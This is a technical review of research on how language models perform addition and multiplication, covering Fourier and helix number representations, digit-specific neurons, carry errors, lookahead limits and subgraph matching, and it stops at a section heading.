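Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found signs that language models represent numbers on circles. They showed that a version of GPT-2 with extra training on addition depends on Fourier features, which are parts of a number's representation that repeat at regular intervals as the number grows. They also found preliminary evidence of these features in larger models without the extra training.

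Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for them in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. At the position of a number *a*, the researchers describe the internal state as

$$\mathrm{helix}(a)=C\,B(a)^{\top},$$

$$B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right].$$

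The first entry grows steadily with *a*. Each cosine and sine pair gives a point that goes once round a circle each time *a* increases by 2, 5, 10 or 100, depending on the pair. The matrix *C*, which the researchers fit to the model, maps these nine coordinates into the model's much larger internal state. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, and the researchers also call a line combined with four circles a helix.

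On a circle with period *T*, the number *a* has the angle 360° × *a*/*T*, with full turns left out. The Clock algorithm adds two numbers by adding their angles:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 195 |

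Addition needs no carrying here either, because it rotates each number as a whole around the circle with period 100, rather than digit by digit. That circle could give the answer almost alone if the model could measure angles precisely, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same difficulty in a small transformer that adds on circles. With one circle, the neighbours of the right answer also get high scores, so the model uses several.

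A simplified calculation shows how the circles work together. Suppose that every circle gives a candidate answer *c* a score equal to the cosine of its angular distance from the sum, and that all four circles count equally:

$$S(c)=\sum_{T\in\{2,5,10,100\}}\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}.$$

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
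| 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circles with short periods rule out 96, which is almost the same as 95 on the circle with period 100. That circle separates 95 from 85, but only by 0.19. The number 195 ties with 95 because it is exactly one full turn away, so the steadily growing coordinate or some longer period has to exclude it. Kantamneni and Tegmark found neurons whose effects on the answer repeat every 200 numbers, and these might exclude 195.

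This readout has the same form as a bag of heuristics. The earlier step, which produces the correct angles for every pair of numbers, would make the Clock an algorithm.

### Testing the helix

A formula can fit a model's internal state even if the model doesn't use the formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore used activation patching to try to restore a correct answer. For 36 + 59, they would store the internal state at "36", run the model on another sum with the same second number, such as 12 + 59, and insert the stored state at "12". They measured how much this raised the model's score for 95, the answer to 36 + 59.

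In GPT-J, inserting the full state raised the right answer's score by 8.34 on average at the best layer. Inserting only the helix's approximation raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much. Using the circles without the steadily growing coordinate raised it by 6.83, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions in which the states vary most and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit. It had no such effect when the order of the numbers was shuffled before fitting, so the formula isn't just flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix from the state did about as much damage as removing the whole state.

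The helix describes numbers less completely for other tasks. It did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and problems such as "x - 36 = 0". The models probably use further structure in their number representations for these tasks.

The researchers then traced the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the score of the answer. The researchers divided the MLPs this way because their outputs change at layer 19. Up to layer 18, the helix for the sum fits the outputs increasingly well, and they affect the answer mainly through later components. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and more of the output affects the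 answer directly.

The researchers also tested the account on single neurons. GPT-J can solve 80% of the prompts using only 4,587 of its neurons, about 1%, when the others are held at their averages. For each of these neurons, the researchers described the total input before activation as a combination of straight lines and waves in *a*, *b* and *a + b*, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. This description uses 27 adjustable numbers per neuron to cover 10,000 sums. When they replaced the real inputs with these calculated ones, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs to the same neurons.

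A compact formula that works this well is good evidence that the neurons are not an arbitrary collection. However, the formula for each neuron can include waves in *a + b*. For the late neurons, which mostly use those terms, the formula describes how they read a sum that the model has already computed, but doesn't explain how the model computed it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model combines the two helices. Adding angles when the numbers are stored as cosines and sines requires multiplication. With α and β as the two angles,

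$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For the last digits of 36 and 59, this gives (−0.809 × 0.809) − (−0.588 × −0.588) = −1, the cosine of 180°. The researchers suspect that the MLPs use identities like this, but they did not find the products. They point out that even one-layer transformers trained to add on a circle use more than one method, including one that other researchers named the "Pizza" algorithm.

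This gap matters for the dispute because the experiments show only circles going into layers 14 to 18 and a circle coming out. A lookup table in those layers would produce the same result if one entry turned 216° and 324° into 180°, another turned 252° and 288° into 180°, and so on. Such a model would represent numbers as the Clock algorithm does but calculate as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" gives a plausible account of why a model would represent numbers on circles. A straight line fitted GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.997. Yet adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Small errors in position are enough to confuse neighbouring numbers, and circles with short periods protect against that.

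The evidence for the Clock is also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, where the helix for the sum accounts for less of the effect at the last position. The Clock explanation works best for a model that gets a fifth of these sums wrong. The researchers think Llama3.1-8B may use additional or modified methods, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

### Separate digits and carries

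Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and their account does not involve circles. Their supplementary test with carries is the most informative one for 36 + 59, where 3 + 5 is 8 but the carry from the units makes the tens digit 9.

Baeumel and colleagues started the test with 347 + 231 = 578 in Llama3-8B. They replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a 2 and a carry. If the units group also passed the carry to the tens, the answer would become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. In the corresponding test for the tens group, the model favoured changing the tens digit without raising the hundreds digit. They infer that the model handles carries somewhere outside these groups.

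A rough path like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku could explain how the model handles the carry. A units group could supply the 5 and a rough estimate of the whole sum could supply the 9, so the model would not need to represent the carry separately. The digit study did not test this, and Llama may work differently.

A model that splits numbers into single digits produces an answer such as 578 one digit at a time, starting with the 5. Baeumel and colleagues studied this first step in Gemma 2 9B, which splits numbers this way. They found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller one for the tens that fades in the last layers, and none for the units. They think the tens group may detect whether a carry will change the first digit. The way a model splits numbers can therefore affect which parts of a sum it works out in parallel.

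Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, applied the final scoring step of GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers, to its intermediate states. On larger sums, the numbers among the top candidates were about the right size after the attention step in layer 28, but the correct answer became likely only around layers 35 to 40. This order offers some support for the idea that the model makes a rough estimate and then corrects it. However, the method detects only information that the final scoring step can read, so the exact last digit might have been present earlier in another form.

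### The same addition for months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come closest to combining the study of neurons with the study of circular representations. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could in principle start at August and move six places round.

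To locate the calculation, the researchers trained a procedure to find the few directions in the internal state that carry the starting month or the number of months to add. When they replaced either quantity with one from another question just before the MLP in layer 18, the model gave the answer implied by the replacement in over 95% of cases. Just after this MLP, the success rate for replacing the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but they could replace the result. The same pattern appeared for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

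They then moved results between tasks. When they inserted the internal result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across such tests, it gave the predicted number in one of these two forms in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month. When they inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a month question, the model answered "February". Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, inserting the result into an addition gave the right sum in 63% of cases. This means the model had often added correctly, reaching 30 in the October example, but failed to convert the sum into a month.

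One would expect the stray answer of 114 if the result lay on circles with periods of up to 100, since 14 and 114 have the same position on all of them. This is compatible with the researchers' explanation that the transplanted state may not contain a hundreds digit, because working with months never requires one.

Addition in layer 18's MLP depends mostly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

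Each of Llama's neurons multiplies the outputs of two pattern detectors, which suits a calculation that needs products. In the questions about hours, one neuron in the group with period 5 has a detector that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and another that responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 on division by 5, such as 6 or 11. The neuron's output is an arrow on the circle with period 5, and the arrows from all the neurons in the group add up to one that points to the remainder of the sum, even though this neuron alone looks like an entry in a lookup table for remainders. On 18:00 plus four hours, for example, the combined arrows point to the position for 22 on each of four circles.

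This partly fills the gap in the Clock account, for one layer of one model. About 17 of the 28 neurons split the calculation this way in the questions about cycles. In ordinary sums, all 28 respond to a mixture of the two numbers, so the calculation is less clear. The researchers could steer the model's answers by moving its internal result along the circles, but they had to make the change ten times larger than normal, which suggests that other components also contribute to the answer.

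Llama has a clear circle of twelve months at the position of "August", but it does not add on that circle. A circle for the answer appears only at the last position, in layers 22 to 25. Finding a circle is therefore not enough to show that a model calculates with it, and this limit also applies to the helix account. The evidence for the number circles is stronger because changing them changes the answers.

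### Two descriptions of one mechanism

The Clock algorithm and the bag of heuristics agree as descriptions of many neurons, but researchers often treat them as rival accounts. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), for example, lists the Clock algorithm as algorithmic evidence and calls the bag of heuristics an opposing view.

A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 and responds most strongly at 180° gets its highest input for sums that end in 5, lower input for sums that end in 4 or 6, and its lowest input for sums that end in 0. Under the matching rule of Nikankin and colleagues, this neuron would get a perfect score for the label "result ends in 5" and be classified as a modulo heuristic, although it is also reading one circle of the helix. Similarly, a neuron that reads the circle with period 100 and responds most strongly at the angle for 92 would be classified as a range heuristic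 for sums near 92, unless it was tested on sums near 192.

Baeumel and colleagues looked at the most selective neurons in each digit group and found one in the units group selective for even results and one in the hundreds group selective for results from 900 to 999. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits, but describe the comparison as small and preliminary.

Some heuristics are harder to describe in terms of waves or digits. A subtraction neuron for multiples of 8 has no matching circle among those with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and it doesn't correspond to a single decimal digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for numbers that start with given digits, such as 9 or 95, which waves also describe badly. The three main studies also used different models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku may have no number helix at all. For small sums, models most likely use a regular scheme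 based on last digits and approximate size, carried out by many imperfect neurons and supplemented by some more specialised rules. The term "bag of heuristics" understates this regularity, and the term "Clock algorithm" implies a combining step that nobody has fully observed in GPT-J.

The main disagreement is whether the model combines all pairs of numbers with one rule or stores separate entries that happen to lie near that rule. Comparing 36 + 59 with 37 + 58 is useful because both sums equal 95 and so have the same answer helix, but their last digits need different lookup entries.

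An experiment in GPT-J or Llama-3.1-8B could separate the two possibilities. Researchers would fit the circle formula to the neurons that combine the numbers, using only waves in *a* and *b* so that the formula does not already contain the sum. They would exclude from the fit every sum that pairs a final 6 with a final 9. Then they would run the model on 36 + 59, replacing the neurons' real inputs with the formula's predictions. If the model answered 95 as reliably as it does for 37 + 58 under the same treatment, one rule would cover both pairs. If it failed mainly on the excluded pairs, the neurons would contain separate entries that the formula can't predict.

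The lookup account needs to be tested within a single model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws these graphs for open models, so researchers no longer have to compare a graph from Claude with a helix from GPT-J. They could suppress the 6 + 9 lookup features and check whether the model can still add 37 + 58. It should still be able to if the sums are stored as separate entries, but if they depend on a shared rule, both should be impaired. The result would be convincing only if the suppression also changed the model's own neurons as expected from the graph, since the substitute model used to draw the graph might have split a shared rule into separate features.

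## Error patterns in arithmetic

Researchers can also study a model's method without looking inside it, by examining its wrong answers, because different imperfect methods tend to produce different errors. For example, long multiplication calculates 47 × 68 by adding 376 (47 × 8) and 2,820 (47 × 60) to get 3,196. The wrong answers below are invented, but each is typical of its method.

| Method | Wrong answer | Kind of error |
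|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication with the last carry dropped | 2,196 | One digit is wrong and the rest are right |
| An estimate of the size alone | 3,210 | The answer is close, but its last digits are unreliable |
| A last-digit rule alone (7 × 8 ends in 6) | 5,716 | The last digit is right and the size is arbitrary |
| Stored answers | 3,264 | This is the exact answer to a neighbouring problem, 48 × 68 |

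A model may combine these methods. Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the rough size and the last digit of a sum, and a model that multiplied in the same way might answer 3,186, which is close to the correct product and has the right last digit. But long multiplication also gives 3,186 if the carry from 7 × 8 = 56 is 4 instead of 5. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of the method a model used, and the useful studies look for patterns across thousands of errors.

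### Products that are nearly right

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits. They included every pair up to two digits times two digits and random samples of the larger sizes. The prompt contained only the problem and an equals sign, and the models could produce at most ten tokens, which left little room for intermediate steps.

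The wrong answers of Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, were off by only 1.1% on average. For 47 × 68 = 3,196, that would be an error of about 35. Errors this small could come from a model that estimates the size of the product well, or from long multiplication with mistakes in the lower columns. A wrong tens digit, for example, can change 3,196 by at most 90, or 2.8%.

Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one. Chance would give about 44%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. If the correct answer were 3,196, for example, the model would replace the 9 with a 7 or a 3 much more often than with an 8. A carry that is off by one always changes the parity of the tens digit, so such errors can explain at most 7.3% of these cases.

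| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit. However, the parity of the tens digit is not the parity of the product, which depends only on the last digit. An answer with the right last digit and the right parity in the tens, such as 3,176 for 47 × 68, has the right remainder on division by 20. A model could find that remainder with a small lookup. Divided by 20, 47 and 68 leave 7 and 8, and 7 × 8 = 56 leaves 16, the same remainder as the correct product, 3,196. Feucht and colleagues found neurons with a period of 20 in Llama's addition, so a rule like this is plausible, but nobody has looked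 for it in Qwen. The rule also can't explain why, in products of two three-digit numbers, 91% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong hundreds digits had the right parity, because the remainder on division by 20 doesn't depend on the hundreds digit.

The pattern disappears in the two highest columns, where 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by one. However, only the largest products have these columns, and the counts are small.

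The parity effect looks more like a rule about remainders than a faulty version of long multiplication, which makes it one of the better pieces of outside evidence for heuristics. Only a few models show it. Llama and Gemma don't, perhaps because they fail too often for any pattern to be visible. Separating the digits with spaces, so that Llama read them one at a time, did not produce the effect either. Qwen3.5-0.8B is slightly more accurate than the larger model in its family but shows a much weaker effect, so the effect doesn't depend on accuracy alone.

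### The frequency of numbers in training data

If a model relies on stored answers, its accuracy should depend on what it saw in training. Razeghi and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) with GPT-J, whose training text is public. They counted how often each number occurs in that text, then asked the model to multiply or add pairs of numbers, with the first below 100 and the second between 1 and 50.

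With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was in the most frequent tenth than in the least frequent tenth. For addition, where it got 88% right, the gap was 16.8 points. The gaps widened to 89.9 points for multiplication and 21.9 for addition when the researchers instead grouped problems by how often the first number occurs near the correct answer.

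These gaps are large, but Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and warn that other factors may be involved. One possible factor is that frequent numbers are often small or round, and 20 is easier to multiply by than 83 under almost any method. The study also measured only accuracy. Checking whether the wrong answers were the right answers to more common problems would have tested more directly whether the model had stored answers.

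Later work has not settled the matter. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found that accuracy on other tasks, such as translation and trivia questions, also rises with the amount of related training text. It notes that either memorisation or better generalisation could explain this. Its mathematical test was uninformative because the models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. Researchers now mostly treat frequency as something to control for. For example, *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists frequency and tokenisation as influences on numerical answers that are unrelated to the arithmetic itself.

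### Carries near a boundary

Addition allows a more exact analysis, because most of the difficulty lies in the carries. A model that writes one digit at a time starts with the leftmost, so it has to determine whether the columns to the right will produce a carry before it has written them.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied arithmetic errors in Qwen3-4B using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped the model at its first wrong digit, so that no error could result from an earlier one. At the digit position they examined most closely, the wrong digit was off by exactly one in 657 of 705 errors (93%).

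Their explanation uses a quantity they call the carry potential. For a given column, let $r_1$ be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry potential is

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots$$

and the correct carry is its whole-number part. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the answer, 651, starts with 6.

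Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds down. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error})=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The fitted noise level for Qwen3-4B is about 0.05. At that level, a carry potential of 1.51 is safe, because the nearest whole number is about ten standard deviations away. But in 128 + 392 + 179 = 699, the tens add up to 18 and the units to 19, so the carry potential is 1.99. The formula gives a 42% chance that noise pushes it past 2, in which case the answer starts with 7.

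The actual error rates peaked near whole numbers and were low between them, as predicted, and the formula fitted them fairly well (*R*² = 0.80). The noise level rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. Error rates for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B followed the same pattern.

Wen and colleagues also trained probes on the model's last layer to read the sum of the digits in the current column and the carry potential. When these values were inconsistent with the digit the model was about to write, the researchers replaced the digit, which raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%. They also tested a variant that replaced the digit at any inconsistency, however small, and gave it the true value of one quantity at a time. Accuracy rose to 96.0% with the true carry, but only to 90.5% with the true column sum. This is good evidence that the column sums are mostly right and that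 the carry is the main source of error.

Their causal test is less convincing. They moved the model's internal state from its typical position for a carry of 1 towards its typical position for a carry of 2, and the answer changed from 4 to 5. Sums near a boundary needed a smaller shift. But they made the shift in the last layer, where it also moved the state from its typical position for writing 4 towards the one for writing 5, so it should change the digit regardless of how the model had computed it.

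If the noise account is right, Qwen3-4B combines all the columns to the right into one estimate, much as the rough path in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates a whole sum, instead of carrying from column to column as people do at school. This method would never fail if it were precise enough, so it is at least as much a noisy algorithm as a heuristic. The errors alone, however, would look like those of a model with a poor rule for carries.

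The account does not extend to multiplication. Bolton and colleagues fitted the same curve to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers, but it did worse than a flat line (*R*² = −1.74). Carries are also much larger in multiplication, up to 17 in 99 × 99, and errors in the partial products may hide any pattern around whole numbers.

### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, explain the same kind of error differently. They propose that a model looks only one column ahead. It adds the digits in that column and, ignoring everything further right, works out the smallest and largest carry that could result. If the two are equal, it uses that carry; otherwise it picks one at random.

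The rule succeeds on 147 + 293 = 440. The tens digits add up to 13, or 14 with a carry from the units. Either total carries 1 into the hundreds, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

The rule fails half the time on 147 + 255 = 402. The tens digits add up to 9, which gives no carry, but a carry from the units would make the sum 10. The rule doesn't determine which case applies, so it starts the answer with either 3 or 4.

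Sums of more numbers are more often ambiguous. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add up to 28, and the units digits of four numbers can carry up to 3. The carry into the hundreds could therefore be 2 or 3, so the rule gives either 8 or 9 as the first digit of the answer.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right in 97.4% of sums of two numbers and 87.8% of sums of four. They consider the two-number figure a close match to the results for Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, which got 97.1% and 94.6% of first digits right without a solved example in the prompt. But their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common, coming from 10 of the 100 pairs. For random digits, the rule would be right only about 95% of the time for two numbers and 85% for four. With one solved example, both models got more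 than 97% right for two numbers, more than the rule would. The models must be using some information from beyond the next column, or guessing better than a coin toss.

The targeted tests are stronger evidence. The researchers wrote five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different pattern of carries. Gemma and Mistral had trouble with the first digit in only two sets, those where the tens digits add up to 9. One set contains sums such as 246 + 155 = 401, in which a carry passes through two columns. The other contains sums such as 256 + 142 = 398, which need no carry, so long chains of carries do not fully explain the difficulty.

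Probing results are consistent with this. While Gemma and Mistral were producing the first digit, a linear probe could identify the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time. But in Llama-3, which writes three digits as a single token, probes could read all three. *Addition in Four Movements* likewise found that probes could read the carries in every column of a three-digit sum almost perfectly by layer 19.

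Llama-3 has the same difficulty at token boundaries. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it has to write "223" before "016", and the 3 depends on a carry that starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in such sums. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) had found a similar pattern in a model with three-digit tokens. When they grouped the digits from the right, 24 of the model's 25 errors were off by one, and nearly all of these were in the last digit of a token. The position of errors therefore depends partly on how the tokenizer splits the numbers, whatever method the model uses to add them.

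Some arithmetic errors depend on the order in which a model writes the digits. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) examined masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in the digits in any order, usually beginning with those they are most confident about. These models failed on long chains of carries. When they had to start from the last digit, so that each carry depended only on digits already in place, one model recovered its accuracy, but another, trained differently, still made many errors. The first model evidently had a local rule that works when the digits come in the right order.

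Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger models, and they acknowledge that the rule doesn't explain why accuracy on sums of 8 to 11 numbers falls even lower than predicted.

### Noise or a short lookahead

Noise and a short lookahead both produce off-by-one answers, mostly in the same sums. They differ in some cases, as the table shows for the carry into the hundreds. The noise figures assume σ = 0.05, the value for Qwen3-4B on longer sums, so only the contrasts matter.

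| Sum | Carry potential | Error rate with a one-digit lookahead | Error rate with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 = 440 | 1.40 | 0% | about 0% |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 141 + 250 = 391 | 0.91 | 50% | 4% |
| 141 + 260 = 401 | 1.01 | 0% | 42% |

The sums 141 + 260 and 141 + 250 would distinguish the two explanations. A model that looks only one digit ahead should predict the carry into the hundreds reliably in 141 + 260, where the tens add up to 10, but not in 141 + 250, where they add up to 9 and the carry depends on the units. A model that uses a noisy estimate of the total should be less reliable on 141 + 260, because 401 is closer to 400 than 391 is.

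Larger models make similar mistakes, but the published counts aren't enough to decide between the two. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several commercial models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Many errors were "close carries", in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These totals include any incoming carry, so a column can total 10 because its digits add up to 10, or because they add up to 9 and it received a carry. A model using a short lookahead has to guess only in the second case.

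Other errors came from misalignment, as if the model had shifted one number by a few places before adding. Together, the two types explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which fits its three-digit tokens.

Bie and colleagues also found that close-carry errors often occur almost independently. If each close carry fails independently with probability *p*, a sum with *n* of them is correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. At a failure rate of 2%, a sum with 15 close carries would be correct 74% of the time. This formula fitted the errors of Gemma 3 27B well, but was less accurate for some other models, which were more reliable on the last close carry.

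A procedure that repeats the same fallible step in each column should produce independent errors, but a bag of local rules applied to each column separately could produce them too. Although the prompt asked for only the answer, some of these models can reason in text before they reply, so the errors may not come from a single forward pass.

Models also make off-by-one errors when they follow a procedure. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) examined small models that had learned to write out the steps of four-digit multiplication. Their typical errors included wrong carries in columns that add up to 9 or 10. Since these models made carry errors while writing out the steps, an answer that is off by one does not show that a model lacks an algorithm.

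## Multi-step tasks and the matching of familiar pieces

A model can know every step of a procedure and still fail to combine them. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, looked for this failure in multi-step problems. They propose that transformers solve such problems by subgraph matching, which means recognising pieces of the computation that appeared in training. A model that works this way would use a bag of heuristics whose rules cover whole stretches of a calculation.

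### A calculation drawn as a graph

Dziri and colleagues draw each problem as a computation graph. Every node is a value, and arrows lead to it from the values needed to compute it. Long multiplication gives roughly this graph for 7 × 49:

| Layer | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | The digits in the problem |
| 1 | 63, 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3, 6 | The last digit of 63 and the carry |
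| 3 | 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 4 | 343 | 34 followed by 3 |

The longest path runs from a digit through 63, 6 and 34 to 343, so the graph has a reasoning depth of 4. Its average parallelism, the number of nodes divided by the depth, is 9/4 = 2.25. Longer numbers make the graph deeper and wider.

These measures describe the graph for long multiplication, and other methods have different graphs. A model could find the last digits of a product from remainders and the first digits from an estimate, as the parity errors of Qwen3.5-2B suggest. Its success would then depend on a different graph from the one the researchers drew.

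The study covers three tasks:

- multiplication of numbers with up to five digits;
- logic-grid puzzles, in which a list of clues determines which owner, pet and other attributes belong to each house;
- a selection problem, in which the model receives a list of whole numbers from −5 to 5 and has to choose those with the highest sum without choosing two neighbours.

For the list 4, 5, 3, the answer to the selection problem is 4 and 3, which add up to 7. Taking the largest number first would give only 5. Dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions to smaller problems, solves the selection problem in a number of steps proportional to the length of the list.

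### The scores of 2023

GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 solved nearly all of the smallest problems and almost none of the largest. On products of two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy also fell as average parallelism rose, and adding solved examples to the prompt didn't change the trend.

Dziri and colleagues then gave GPT-3 extra training on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 selection problems and 41,000 puzzles. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples included every intermediate step. Small networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training examples, so the researchers continued the multiplication training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, but GPT-3 still did not generalise.

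Failure on larger problems doesn't show how a model solved the smaller ones, so it is weaker evidence for matching than it seems. A model could learn a real procedure for numbers of up to three digits that depends on each digit's position, and that procedure would have no step for a fourth digit.

The scores are now out of date. Even the small Qwen3.5-2B got more than half of Bolton and colleagues' products right, though those problems were on average easier than multiplying two three-digit numbers. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out reasoning. GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes, and the question length at which models reach that rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Anyone who argues that transformers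 can't combine steps has to explain this steady growth.

### Familiar subgraphs and correct answers

The case for matching begins with answers that are partly right. For an output digit $Y$ and some of the input digits $X$, Dziri and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{RelativeIG}(Y,X)=\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about a value. The result is 1 if $X$ determines $Y$ completely and 0 if $X$ is no help. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so it scores 1, and the first digit depends strongly on their first digits. The models did learn these patterns, along with the order of magnitude and the number of trailing zeros. This fits the combination of rough size and exact last digit that Lindsey and colleagues found for addition.

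The main evidence concerns longer stretches of calculation. A node's full computation is the node together with everything that leads to it. For the 34 in the graph above, it includes 28, 6, 63 and the three digits of the problem. The same computation occurs in 27 × 49 and 7 × 149, since both require multiplying 49 by 7. Dziri and colleagues counted how often the full computations in each test problem had appeared in training. In multiplication and the selection task, these computations had appeared significantly more often for problems the model got right than for problems it got wrong.

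The researchers say that this correlation suggests pattern matching "may be the cause" of correct answers. One reason to doubt this is that frequent pieces are often easy. A short product like 7 × 49 is part of many longer ones, so its steps are common in training, but it also has fewer steps to get wrong. A model that did long multiplication with occasional mistakes would show the same correlation.

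The measure also seems biased, because it takes the graph of a test problem from the steps the model wrote, while the training graphs contain only correct steps. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 64, neither that node nor anything computed from it can match a training graph, assuming that a match requires equal values, as the definition implies. Wrong answers would then look unfamiliar simply because they are wrong. A fairer test would remove one piece from training, such as every problem that multiplies 49 by 7, and compare accuracy on those problems with accuracy on equally hard ones.

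Dziri and colleagues checked each written step and found that the models usually got single steps right, but that errors spread to later steps. Yet when a model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size not included in its fine-tuning, 82.3% of its correct answers followed at least one mistake. The researchers suspect that the model remembered the products from its original training. There are 810,000 such products, so it's hard to believe that it had stored many of them. It may have found at least part of the answer in a way that its written steps didn't show.

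### Errors that compound

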